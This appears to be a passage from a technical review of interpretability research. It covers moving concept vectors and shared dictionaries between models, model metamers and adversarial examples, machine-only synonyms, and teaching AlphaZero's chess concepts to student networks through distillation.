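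Another possibility is that models recognize and use a concept in partly different places. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied relations such as "opposite of" in four language models, posing each one in English, in a second language and as a multiple-choice question. One set of attention heads, the components that move information between words, had the most influence on the answers. Another set had the most similar activations when the relation was the same, even if the format differed. The top 20 heads of each kind had at most four in common in any model.

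Vectors built from the influential heads steered more strongly when the format stayed the same, but they also brought in the format of their source prompts. In one example, where the models had to give the opposite of "salty", such a vector taken from multiple-choice prompts made an opening bracket 53 percentage points more likely, whereas the vector from the other heads made "sweet" 35 points more likely. Opiełka and colleagues didn't move anything between models, but if the same division exists elsewhere, a transferred probe could rely on the stable part of a concept while steering depends on parts that vary more from model to model.

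Reading doesn't always transfer better than steering, however. *VERS* (2026) reports that a direction from a small Qwen3 model made every larger Qwen3 model tested, including one with 235 billion weights, reason more briefly and express doubt less often. A separate tool that describes the small model's activations in words worked only partly on larger models. Activations rebuilt from its descriptions recovered 33% to 39% of the variation in those models, compared with 63% in the small one. This doesn't contradict Sadeghi and Becker, because describing a whole activation is much harder than detecting one concept, but it shows that how well reading transfers depends on how much one tries to read.

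### Ruling out other explanations

Steering can have an effect even when the vector doesn't carry the concept. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) used language vectors within one model to improve its answers to mathematics problems. The average score was 65.9 with each language's own vector, 63.6 with the vector of the most similar language, and 62.1 with the vector of the least similar. Random directions of the same length, chosen by the same procedure, scored 62.4. Most of the gain from the most similar language's vector therefore needed no information about language, so it isn't evidence of transfer between languages.

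Random directions are most informative when they disturb the model as much as the real vector does. Matching the vectors' lengths doesn't guarantee this. At the layers Sadeghi and Becker used, a typical activation in Gemma was about 4,000 times as long as one in LLaMA, and even a vector scaled to the same fraction of that length disturbed Gemma far more. On questions where LLaMA's wrong answers kept changing, a random direction that caused equal disturbance raised the share of answers that expressed ignorance by 7 percentage points, compared with 44 for the "unknown" vector. Even when two vectors disturb a model equally on neutral text, one may still harm its performance on the task more.

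Researchers also need to test concepts that played no part in fitting the map. Leaving out the exact word isn't always enough, because fitting a map on "dogs" also largely fits it to "dog". For image classifiers, Murphy and Brostow also left out classes closely related to the test classes. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) fitted maps on ordinary photographs and neutral faces, then used the maps to move vectors for six emotions.

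The emotion vectors steered the receiving models selectively, although their cosine similarity to those models' own vectors was only 0.18 to 0.29. Sadeghi and Becker found that sentiment vectors moved into Gemma steered it about 70% as strongly as Gemma's own, despite similarities of −0.17 and −0.02. Most of Gemma's own vector seems to lie along directions that have little to do with sentiment. So a low similarity doesn't show that a transfer failed, and researchers have to test what the moved vector does.

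### Dictionaries shared by several models

All these methods start with a vector from one model. Researchers can instead train a sparse autoencoder on several models at once to learn a single list of features, called a dictionary, for all of them. This suits unnamed concepts because researchers don't have to choose a concept in advance.

Autoencoders trained separately on each model can learn different features even from the same data, so many features in one model's autoencoder have no match in another's. A crosscoder avoids this by combining the models' activations into one short list of active features, from which it reconstructs each model's activation separately. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that this gives each feature its own vector in every model. If that vector is long in one model and close to zero in another, the feature seems to belong to the first model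 only.

The training method can distort this comparison. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* warns that an older way of keeping the list short can make shared features look specific to one model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes the opposite bias, in which training favours shared features because a feature that helps reconstruct both models reduces the total error more than a feature that helps reconstruct only one.

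*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) builds one dictionary of features for four language models from different families, each with about a billion weights. In half of the training steps, the four models jointly determine which features are active in a passage. If they did this in every step, each feature would be active in all four models at once, and the procedure itself would make the models seem to agree. In the other half, therefore, one randomly chosen model determines the active features alone.

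The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variation in the models' activations on average, compared with 83.1% for separate dictionaries. When each model selected features alone, the correlation between a feature's strength in one model and its strength in another was 1.8 times as high as for matched features from separate dictionaries. An earlier method, SPARC, had higher correlations than SharedSAE when the models selected features together but lower ones when they selected alone, so some of SPARC's apparent agreement came from the joint selection.

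Ognev and colleagues also replaced each model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, and the models predicted text nearly as well as they did with reconstructions from separate dictionaries. This shows that the features together preserve most of the information needed to predict text. Showing that any single feature has the same effect in all four models would require a steering test of that feature in each one.

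A shared dictionary may also help find concepts that only one model has. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes learning one dictionary for what the models share and a private one for what is left over in each model. An unnamed concept that other models lack should end up in a private dictionary, but so might a shared concept that the method failed to match. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to search the other models for the concept directly.

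## Inputs built from one network and shown to other networks and to people

Researchers can build an input that one network classifies as, say, a cat, and show it to other networks to see whether they also classify it as a cat. Unlike moving a concept vector or training a shared dictionary, this test doesn't require researchers to fit anything to the models they compare. People can take the test too, by naming what the picture shows.

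### How to make a model metamer

In research on colour vision, metamers are physically different lights that look the same because the eye responds to them identically. A model metamer, the kind of image that Athanasiadis and colleagues used to train stitching layers, is the equivalent for a network. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, make one as follows:

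1. They show the network a natural image x and record its activation A(x) at the chosen layer.
2. They fill a second image, x′, with random noise.
3. They measure the mismatch, |A(x′) − A(x)| / |A(x)|.
4. They calculate how a slight change to each pixel would affect the mismatch, and adjust all the pixels a little in the direction that reduces it. The network's weights stay fixed.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4, for a total of 24,000 adjustments.

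A small example shows why a metamer may look wrong. Suppose an image has three pixels, and a network layer has two units. The first unit adds the first two pixels, and the second copies the third pixel. The natural image (4, 2, 5) then has the activation (6, 5). If the noise happens to be (1, 1, 1), the adjustments raise the first two pixels equally and end at (3, 3, 5), which also has the activation (6, 5). If the noise is (0, 4, 1), they end at (1, 5, 5). All three images have the same activation because it doesn't depend on the difference between the first two pixels. Researchers call a difference that doesn't affect a system's response an invariance. If people need the contrast between those two pixels to see a cat in the picture, they won't see one in the metamers.

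If two images produce the same activations at one layer, they also do so at every later layer, because each layer receives only what the previous one passes on. Later layers can discard further differences between images. Metamers that match the original at an early layer usually look much like it, whereas those that match only at a late layer can look very different.

### What people and other networks recognize

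Feather and colleagues made metamers of 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as bears, bicycles and clocks. They kept a metamer only if its activation matched the original's much better than the activations of randomly paired inputs match each other, and if the network gave it the same label as the original. Participants saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and then chose one of 16 icons, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. No participant saw more than one version of the same photograph. Each experiment had about 20 participants, and the main experiments covered ten image-recognition networks.

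People identified natural photographs about 89% of the time or better. For every network, people were less accurate on metamers made from later layers, and they were close to chance at the last layers. Their mistakes there had no detectable pattern, so people weren't consistently seeing some other object. The networks recognized their own metamers about as well as the original photographs.

The results for sound were similar. Participants heard two-second speech clips and typed the word in the middle, out of 793 possible words. Metamers from the late layers of speech-recognition networks sounded like noise, and people could rarely identify the words. Networks trained on unlabeled images also produced unrecognizable metamers, as did networks trained on Stylized ImageNet, a dataset that pushes them to rely on shape instead of texture.

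The team then showed each network's metamers to the other networks, which also mostly failed to recognize those from an ordinary network's late layers. For each of 219 layers from visual networks and 144 from auditory ones, the team calculated how often people recognized the layer's metamers and how often the other networks did on average. The rank correlation between the two rates was 0.86 for one sense and 0.94 for the other.

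Feather and colleagues conclude that each network has invariances of its own, beyond those its task requires. If people failed to recognize a network's metamers only because networks in general process inputs differently from people, other networks should have recognized them. The speech networks provide a small check on this reasoning, since metamers transferred between them somewhat better than between the image networks. This may be because the speech networks all began with the same fixed simulation of the inner ear and so discarded some of the same information.

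The objection to training stitching layers on metamers applies here too. The images are so unusual that networks may respond to them differently even if they rely on the same features of real photographs. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that failing the test shows only that a representation can't fully account for how people recognize things, not that it is missing from the brain. Passing also proves little, because a network that simply copied its input would have perfectly recognizable metamers.

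### Making metamers easier to recognize

Adversarial training was the most effective of the changes that made a network's metamers more recognizable. Researchers repeatedly find the small change to an image that most misleads the network, then teach the network to give its original answer for the changed image. Both people and other networks recognized the metamers of adversarially trained networks more often. Training with random changes of the same size didn't have this effect. Even after adversarial training, late-layer metamers remained harder to recognize than natural images.

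Other networks also recognized inputs more easily when the inputs were built from an adversarially trained network. Feather and colleagues infer that adversarial training removes some of the invariances peculiar to a network, because replacing them with new ones would not have helped other networks recognize the inputs.

Resistance to misleading changes doesn't seem to make a network's metamers more recognizable by itself. Among 25 adversarially trained image networks, those that resisted such changes better didn't have significantly more recognizable metamers (a correlation of 0.31). Two modified versions of AlexNet also differed, though they were about equally resistant. One blurs its activations slightly before reducing their resolution, and its metamers were much more recognizable to people and to other networks than those of the other version, which begins with filters modeled on the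 primate visual system.

People might have idiosyncratic invariances too. One person's metamers might look like noise to everyone else, but nobody can make them, because the procedure needs full access to the observer's internal responses. Feather and colleagues argue that recognition systems need not be this idiosyncratic, since fairly simple changes made networks less so. This shows that much of the idiosyncrasy is avoidable in networks, but not how much of it people have.

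If the trouble comes from the quirks of individual networks, building an image to suit several networks should help. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*. They adjusted an image for ten steps to match the original in one network, then for ten steps in the next, and so on through the group, repeating the cycle 4,000 times. They used layers 20%, 50% and 80% of the way through each network and tested the images on about 25 networks outside the group.

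The method worked for a group of four convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture. On average, other networks recognized 42% of the late-layer metamers, compared with less than 20% in most of the team's earlier experiments. The trade-off was lower recognition of early-layer metamers, at only 48%. Results also varied widely among the recognizing networks.

Late-layer metamers from a group of four vision transformers were neither natural-looking nor recognizable. Adversarially trained transformers produced pictures that looked natural but that other networks often misclassified. So combining networks doesn't remove every peculiarity, perhaps because networks with similar designs can share some of them. Shared peculiarities could also appear among universal dimensions, the components of similarity structure that recur across many independently trained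 networks. Lukas and colleagues call the convolutional group's metamers more human-like, but they judged this by eye and with automatic measures of image quality, without testing any participants.

### Patterns that networks share and people cannot see

People and other networks tend to fail together on metamers, but they often differ on adversarial examples. An adversarial example is a natural image changed so slightly that people barely notice, but enough to switch a network's answer from the correct "cat" to "dog". The same change often fools other networks too, including some with different designs and training data.

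*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) explains this by proposing that photographs contain faint patterns that help predict what is in the image. Separately trained networks learn to use the same patterns, so altering them fools all the networks.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If y is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, a feature is useful when the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even after an opponent changes every image in the worst permitted way:

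E[min<sub>δ</sub> y·f(x + δ)] > 0,

where E is the average over images and δ is the change. Suppose the shape of the ears has an average of 0.8, and the worst permitted change lowers it by 0.1. The result is 0.7, so this feature is robust. A faint pattern in the fur might have an average of 0.6 that an opponent can lower by 1, leaving −0.4. The pattern is useful on ordinary photographs, but under attack it points to the wrong animal. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both.

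To test the idea, the team made a training set that looks mislabeled:

1. They took a photograph, say of a cat, and picked a class at random, say "dog".
2. They changed the photograph very slightly, until an ordinary network classified it as a dog.
3. They labeled the result "dog" and added it to the training set.
4. They trained a new network on many such pictures and tested it on normal photographs with the correct labels.

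To a person, the labels in the new training set look random. Ears and tails don't help the network learn these labels, because the team chose them without regard to what the pictures showed. Yet the new network classified normal photographs with good accuracy, so it must have learned from the faint patterns, and those patterns must also occur in real photographs of dogs.

Another of their experiments is similar to the metamer test. The team adjusted one photograph until its activation near the end of an ordinary network matched that of a second, unrelated photograph. The result still looked more like the first photograph, but they gave it the second one's label. New networks trained on these pictures did well on normal photographs, even when their design differed from the original network's. When the team instead matched activations in an adversarially trained network, the new networks also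 did well on normal photographs and became much harder to fool.

Ilyas and colleagues let new networks learn from thousands of labeled examples, whereas Feather and colleagues tested whether already trained networks could recognize metamers without further training. A recognition test could miss a pattern that a second network can learn, so the result from Ilyas and colleagues doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that other networks mostly fail on late-layer metamers.

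These patterns are among the best candidates for something machines have learned and people haven't. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) argues that they are not just accidents of one training set, because they help predict labels on new data. People may miss them because human eyesight isn't sharp enough, or because people can't take in a pattern spread thinly over a whole image. But some adversarial examples don't rely on useful patterns. Ilyas and colleagues mention a method for making these, and networks can't learn to classify normal photographs from them.

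### Do such changes affect people at all?

The first studies disagreed about whether people can anticipate the labels machines give to misleading images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people could do this for many kinds of image, including some that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that people's agreement with the machines was weak and varied greatly across participants and images. Much of it seemed to come from educated guesses, since an image's colours may fit one of the offered labels better than the rest. When the researchers controlled for factors such as the choice of images and labels, agreement fell almost to chance.

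Many of the images in the early studies also looked obviously artificial. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, made subtler changes to natural photographs, computed with a group of networks. In their first experiment, 38 people briefly saw a photograph and chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". Changes that pushed the networks toward the wrong label raised people's error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval), compared with the same changes turned upside down. But the changes were fairly large, up to 32 steps on the 255-step scale of pixel brightness, and might simply have covered up important parts of the picture.

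Three further experiments used smaller changes, of 2 to 16 steps. Participants saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side, with no time limit, and chose the one that looked more like a given class.

| The two versions | Class in the question | Participants | Bias toward the networks' choice (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pushed toward the true class, the other away from it | The true class | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
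| One pushed toward a wrong class, the other with the same change mirrored | That wrong class | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| Each pushed toward a different wrong class | One of the two wrong classes | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

Participants slightly favoured the version of a truck that the networks scored as more cat-like, and larger changes had more effect. If neither version looked at all like a cat, participants should have chosen each equally often. The mirrored version contains the same colours overall, so a preference for certain colours can't easily explain the result. In the third experiment, both versions had misleading changes, so participants couldn't succeed just by choosing the less damaged picture.

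The bias also varied from image to image in line with the responses of a network that was not used to compute the changes. People therefore seem somewhat sensitive to the patterns that networks share, especially those used by networks that rely more on shape. But the effect on people is tiny compared with the effect on networks, which confidently give the wrong answer. Veerabadran and colleagues could detect it only by making the visible content useless for answering the question. A pattern may thus be partly available to people even if they would not notice it and could not describe it.

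### Words that affect machines in unexpected ways

The same kind of test is possible with language. Hewitt and colleagues found that asking for "a lack answer" shortened the replies of both Gemma and Gemini. They call such expressions machine-only synonyms. Gemma suggested these synonyms for new words that the researchers had trained. Each new word, like every other word, is represented by a list of numbers, and the researchers adjusted only that list until the word produced the desired kind of answer. For each word, they used 2,100 examples based on 700 questions.

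They tested each synonym by substituting it for the new word in 100 other questions and measuring how much it closed the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples. The single-sentence examples were on average 41.7 sentences shorter than the usual answers, and asking for "a lack answer" shortened Gemma's answers by 27.1 sentences, or 65% of that gap. The table gives some of the other synonyms.

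| What the new word meant | Gemma's suggested synonym | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in a single sentence | "statement" | 86% |
| Answer in a single sentence | "record" | 0% |
| Give a short answer | "identical" | 57% |
| Flatter the user | "unrivaled" | 25% |
| Refuse to answer | "nonfunctional" | 44% |
| Give a wrong answer | "tiny" | 24% |

The trained words closed 92% of the gap on average across seven concepts, while the best synonym for each closed 39%. The failure of "record" is a useful control because it shows that an odd request doesn't automatically make Gemma brief. Other results are harder to interpret. For example, "tiny" might produce answers so short that the grading model marks them wrong, in which case its effect would make sense to a person too.

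Hewitt and colleagues report trying only one of these words, "lack," in a second model. They don't report a control word for Gemini, so any strange request might have shortened its answers. To show that machines share a synonym that people don't have, one would need to try many such words in models from different companies. One would also need to give people the same requests, since some might guess that "a lack answer" leaves most things out.

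### What other networks can predict about people

Feather and colleagues suggest using other networks to screen metamers before testing them on people. The strong correlation between how well networks and people recognize metamers supports this, but part of it comes from the difference between early and late layers. Early-layer metamers look like the original, so nearly every observer recognizes them, while late-layer ones look like noise and nearly every observer fails. Comparisons of the same layers in different versions of a network provide better evidence. Adversarial training and blurring made metamers more recognizable both to people and to other networks, which the difference between early and late layers can't explain.

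A rank correlation compares only the order of the layers. Suppose people recognize 90%, 60% and 8% of the metamers from three layers, and other networks recognize 88%, 20% and 7%. The correlation is 1, although people recognize three times as many of the middle layer's metamers as the networks do. Each figure in the real data is also an average over many images and networks, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular network will predict how people respond to a particular image.

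Screening with other networks is also better for rejecting candidates than for approving them, because the prediction is less reliable when other networks succeed than when they fail. Feather and colleagues didn't select metamers for being recognizable to several networks. Selecting images that way may pick out patterns that only networks use. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* describes a case where several networks confidently gave an image the same label but people seldom agreed with it.

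Recognition also requires the observer to know the concept already. The participants chose among familiar objects or English words, and an unnamed concept would have no word or icon to choose. People who recognize nothing in its prototypes at first might still learn to tell them from other examples, just as the new networks learned from pictures that seemed mislabeled. These experiments didn't measure learning in people, so their results aren't enough to predict which concepts people could learn this way.

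## Teaching a concept to a student network

A network that doesn't recognize a concept may still be able to learn it, so some researchers give it a lesson before testing it. A teacher network that has the concept supplies examples and answers to a student network that seems to lack it. Teachability is how much the student then improves on examples of the concept that weren't in the lesson.

Schut and colleagues relied on this test in their search for new chess concepts, with AlphaZero as the teacher. They showed four grandmasters only the concepts that a weaker network could learn, and all four solved more puzzles after studying AlphaZero's answers. The 2023 preprint and the revised 2025 article differ in a few details.

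### Finding a concept in a choice between lines of play

AlphaZero uses a network to give each possible move a probability and estimate who is winning. A search then explores sequences of moves and replies, called lines, and picks the most promising one. Schut and colleagues compare the line AlphaZero picks with one it rejects, assuming that some concept explains the choice. The concept might be something the chosen line increases, such as how active the pieces are, or something it avoids, such as losing a piece. The researchers skip pairs of lines that AlphaZero rates about equally, because the choice between those may be arbitrary.

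Let z<sup>+</sup><sub>t</sub> be the activation t moves into the chosen line, and z<sup>−</sup><sub>t</sub> the activation t moves into the rejected one. For a concept that the chosen line increases, they look for the vector v that solves

minimize |v|<sub>1</sub> such that v·z<sup>+</sup><sub>t</sub> ≥ v·z<sup>−</sup><sub>t</sub> at every step t,

where |v|<sub>1</sub> is the sum of v's numbers, ignoring minus signs. Minimizing this sum sets most of the numbers to zero, which reflects the requirement that a concept contain nothing irrelevant. For a concept that the chosen line avoids, they reverse the inequality.

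This invented example uses a layer of three units. The inequalities as written allow a vector of zeros, so the example also requires the chosen line to score at least 1 point more than the rejected line at each step.

| Step | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (2, 1, 0) |
| 2 | (4, 1, 3) | (2, 2, 2) | (2, −1, 1) |

The vector (1, 1, 1) puts the chosen line ahead by 3 points at the first step and 2 at the second, but its numbers add up to 3. The vector (0.5, 0, 0) puts it ahead by exactly 1 point at both steps, and its numbers add up to 0.5, the smallest total possible. The method would therefore return (0.5, 0, 0), which depends on the first unit alone.

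Schut and colleagues also use rejected lines that branch off from later points in the chosen line. Each rejected line adds inequalities, so fewer vectors fit and the result is less likely to mix several concepts.

They applied the method to two late layers in which positions from AlphaZero's games had spread over more dimensions than positions from human games. Each layer produces 16,384 numbers. With that many to adjust and comparatively few inequalities, some vector will nearly always fit. A vector that fits is therefore only a candidate, as with probes. Some vectors also apply to only one position.

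To favour advanced concepts, Schut and colleagues searched positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. They report 3,974 such positions in the preprint.

### Prototypes, the student and the lesson

For each candidate, Schut and colleagues looked for prototypes, which are positions that show the concept strongly. A position qualifies if its chosen and rejected lines satisfy the same inequalities with the same concept vector. In one prototype, most players would capture on h5 with a rook to continue an attack on the black king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board. The team describes the concept roughly as manoeuvres that span the board, but warns that such labels oversimplify.

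The student had to understand chess but lack the concept. The team chose it from AlphaZero's checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. They took the latest checkpoint whose top move matched the finished network's in fewer than 20% of the test prototypes.

They split the prototypes at random into a lesson and a test. During the lesson, they adjusted the student's weights to reduce

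Σ<sub>x</sub> KL(π<sub>teacher</sub>(x), π<sub>student</sub>(x)), where KL(p, q) = Σ<sub>m</sub> p(m) log(p(m)/q(m)).

The first sum runs over the positions x in the lesson and the second over the possible moves m. Each π(x) is a network's list of move probabilities for position x. The KL divergence is zero when the two lists are identical and grows as they differ more.

Suppose the teacher gives three moves probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.7 log(3.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.7) + 0, or about 0.63. If the lesson changes the student's probabilities to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the divergence falls to about 0.03. The test counts only how often the student's most probable move is also the teacher's. In this example, their most probable moves differ before the lesson and match after it.

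### Separating the concept from general chess lessons

Any lesson from a much stronger player might improve the student's chess. Schut and colleagues therefore gave the same student a different lesson, using random positions from AlphaZero's games, and tested the results of both lessons on both kinds of position. The table illustrates this comparison with invented figures for how often the student agrees with the teacher.

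| Lesson | Unseen prototypes | Unseen random positions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 40% |
| Random positions | 28% | 45% |
| Prototypes | 50% | 49% |

The prototype lesson raises agreement on unseen prototypes by 32 points. The random lesson raises it by 10, so the other 22 points depend on which positions were in the lesson. But the prototype lesson also does 4 points better than the random lesson on random positions, where the concept may be irrelevant. If prototypes are better teaching material in general, that might explain about 4 of the 22 points, with the concept itself accounting for the other 18.

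In the real experiment, the prototype lesson also did better on both tests. It may have done better on random positions because the concepts are useful in many positions, or because the prototypes are more instructive for reasons unrelated to the concept, such as having a clearer best move. A lesson on a different concept is a better control here because it also consists of prototypes. In the preprint, Schut and colleagues report that teaching a student one concept helped it more with related concepts than with unrelated ones, after correcting for the effect of random lessons. This result is harder to explain by the general quality of the prototypes.

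The student also learned quickly. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it agreed with the teacher on a concept's test positions about as often as AlphaZero did after 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of self-play. (The preprint gives the upper figure as 100,000.) However, AlphaZero had to discover good moves by playing, whereas the student received the finished network's probabilities.

This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. Schut and colleagues link that figure to the 20% rule for choosing the student, so some candidates may have been removed because no suitable checkpoint played their prototypes badly enough, not because teaching failed. Even a filter this strict can let through a few candidates that did well by luck when many are tested.

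### Scoring novelty

A teachable concept may still be one that people already know. To check for this, the team summarized the activations from AlphaZero's games by a set of k directions, and those from human games by another set of k directions. They then measured how well each set could reconstruct the concept vector:

novelty = min<sub>β</sub> |v − Σβ<sub>i</sub>h<sub>i</sub>|² − min<sub>γ</sub> |v − Σγ<sub>i</sub>a<sub>i</sub>|².

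Here h<sub>i</sub> are the directions from human games, a<sub>i</sub> are those from AlphaZero's games, and β<sub>i</sub> and γ<sub>i</sub> are the respective weights that best reconstruct the concept vector from each set. Suppose the concept vector is (3, 4) and each set has a single direction, (1, 0) for human games and (0, 1) for AlphaZero's. The best reconstruction from human games is (3, 0), with a squared error of 16. The best reconstruction from AlphaZero's games is (0, 4), with a squared error of 9. The novelty score is 16 − 9 = 7.

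The team kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions reconstructed it better for every value of k they tried. This test removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability stage. Out of 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the teachability stage and 17 or 18 would pass both.

The score compares games rather than what people know, so it could miss an idea that grandmasters understand but rarely play, either because the chance seldom arises or because it is risky against a human opponent. The team found the concept vectors using positions from AlphaZero's games, which may give AlphaZero's directions an advantage from the start.

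### The student was an earlier version of the teacher

The teacher was the same network as the student after more training, so the two shared an architecture, an input format and the same kind of self-play. It was therefore already clear that such a network could learn the concept. The experiment shows that a small set of examples can teach it much faster than ordinary training does. It doesn't show that a network with a different history could learn from the same examples. A shared starting point may matter a great deal, since students that begin from their teacher's initialization can pick up its traits even from unrelated data.

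If the student disagrees with the teacher about moves, that is also weak evidence that it lacks the particular concept. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* describes a period of rapid learning in which AlphaZero developed its knowledge of openings at about the same time as many human concepts became detectable in its activations. A checkpoint from before or during this period may lack many ordinary concepts too. It might also have the concept in question but choose another move because it misjudges something else about the position.

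The student may also learn something other than the concept. If the best move in most of a concept's prototypes is a quiet queen move, a student that has only learned to choose such moves more often will also do well on the unseen prototypes.

Researchers could also ask the student directly whether an unfamiliar position has the concept. Kim and colleagues would test a person this way after a lesson of examples and machine-written quizzes. A network could take the same test if researchers added an output for the answer. Researchers could also check whether a probe for the concept works better in the student after the lesson than before.

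### What a student copies from its teacher

Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers mostly use it to make a small network perform nearly as well as a large one. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) describes the standard loss, which has one part that rewards correct answers and another that rewards matching the teacher's probabilities. The AlphaZero lesson used only the second part.

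A teacher's probabilities contain more information than its final answers. For example, a network that is 90% sure a picture shows a cat may give "dog" 9% and "truck" 0.01%. A student can learn from these probabilities that this cat looks more like a dog than a truck. *Transferring Inductive Biases through Knowledge Distillation* (2020) notes that researchers often call such information "dark knowledge".

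Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) found in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* that distillation can also make a student more like its teacher in where it locates objects, which adversarial examples fool it and which changes to an image it ignores. Training meant to teach a student one concept may therefore change many other things about it.

In the simplest case, a student can copy a teacher without learning any rule. Suppose the teacher multiplies an input's three numbers by hidden weights (2, −1, 3) and adds up the results. The input (1, 0, 0) gets a score of 2, (0, 1, 0) gets −1 and (0, 0, 1) gets 3. A student of the same kind can work out all the weights from these three scores, and will then agree with the teacher on every input. *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* (2021) proves that a linear student exactly recovers its teacher's weights when it has at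 least as many training examples as each input has numbers.

With fewer examples, under mild assumptions, the student finds the best approximation that those examples allow. If it is trained on only the first two inputs, it learns the weights (2, −1, 0). It then matches the teacher's score of 4 for (3, 2, 0), but it also scores (3, 2, 1) as 4, while the teacher scores it as 7. Although AlphaZero is far from linear, a student trained on its examples might similarly match it on inputs that resemble those examples and fail on others.

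Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, show that this kind of copying can produce correct answers even when there is no rule to learn. They made 6,000 sequences of three random numbers and randomly assigned each one of 1,000 labels. A GPT-2 network, the teacher, memorized all, or nearly all, of them. Other GPT-2 networks trained on the teacher's probabilities for some of the sequences and then guessed the labels of the rest. Random guesses would be correct about 0.1% of the time.

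| Share of sequences in the lesson | Correct on the other sequences |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21% |
| 50% | 52% |
| 80% | 65% |

A sequence's label can't be inferred from the sequence itself, so the students must have got the information from the teacher's probabilities for other sequences. The students and the teacher had the same architecture and had all been pretrained on text, which may have helped.

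The result depends on a setting called temperature. A network computes a score s<sub>i</sub> for each answer, then turns the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(s<sub>i</sub>/τ), where τ is the temperature. For scores of 4, 2 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, while a temperature of 10 gives 40.2%, 32.9% and 26.9%. A higher temperature makes the differences between the less likely answers easier for a student to learn from. Behrens and Zdeborová found that, in smaller networks, removing the smallest probabilities hurt the students' performance on the held-out labels.

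They also tried a task that does have a rule, adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 113. They stopped training some teachers early, when the teachers had memorized their training sums but had mostly not learned to add. At a temperature of 10, students of these teachers could learn to answer the teacher's other memorized sums perfectly, but did no better than the teacher on sums it had never seen. At a temperature of 0.1, where the probabilities are close to plain answers, students could learn to add and outperform the teacher. A student that imitates its teacher closely can therefore miss a rule that it might have learned from plain answers.

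In the chess experiment, success on unseen prototypes shows that the student didn't simply memorize, but it could still be copying AlphaZero's general behaviour. The random lesson partially controls for this because it also uses AlphaZero's probabilities. However, prototypes may reveal more than random positions do about how AlphaZero plays similar positions.

Measuring information gives a more formal description of what a student can gain. *Quantifying Knowledge Distillation Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) defines the knowledge available for distillation as the information about the task that the teacher's activations contain and the student's don't. Suppose the right answer consists of the results of two coin flips, and the teacher's activations reveal both while the student's reveal only one. The teacher's activations then contain 2 bits of information about the answer,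 and 1 bit is left to teach. If the student's activations already reveal both flips, nothing is left to teach, even if the student answers badly because its later layers misuse the information. The 20% rule in the chess experiment can't distinguish a student that lacks information from one that misuses it, because the rule is based only on the student's moves.

### Lessons between language models

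Language models can teach each other through written text as well as through probabilities. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave five models the reasoning that another model had written while solving a problem, with any statement of the final answer removed. On 100 medical calculations, sharing the same reasoning raised agreement between models from 25% to as much as 66%, including agreement on wrong answers.

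The effect on accuracy depended on which model supplied the reasoning. OpenThinker, a model with 7 billion weights, answered 24% of the problems correctly with its own reasoning and 44% with reasoning from the larger GPT-OSS. But GPT-OSS's accuracy fell from 43% to 24% when it received reasoning from a model with 1.5 billion weights. In another experiment, extra training on such problems increased the agreement that one small model's reasoning produced among the other models from 11% to 39%, but their average accuracy hardly changed (29%, compared with 30%). Agreement with a teacher is therefore a poor measure of a lesson's quality unless the teacher is reliable. This matters less when the teacher is AlphaZero, because it plays better than any person.

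Pal and colleagues tested whether models could follow an explanation, not whether they could learn from it. The models answered the same problem that the explanation was about, and an explanation that works through most of a calculation leaves the model little to do. A test of teachability would have the models solve a new problem after reading the explanation.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes training small student models to predict a larger model's answers. Some students learned from the answers alone, and others also learned from the larger model's explanations. Both groups then predicted the larger model's answers to altered questions. When the explanations were written-out reasoning, the benefit to students mostly matched the benefit to another language model that acted as a judge. When the explanations filled in a template with the words that most influenced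 the answer, the two measures agreed weakly or even gave opposite results. An explanation that helps a capable judge may therefore be of little use to a student.

Researchers can also train the teacher to write better explanations. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) gave problems and their solutions to a model with 7 billion weights and trained it to explain them. The model received a higher reward when a student model, after reading an explanation, assigned a higher probability to the correct solution. Repeating the solution would achieve this, so the reward also fell if the explanation contained steps to which the student would assign a low probability given only the question.

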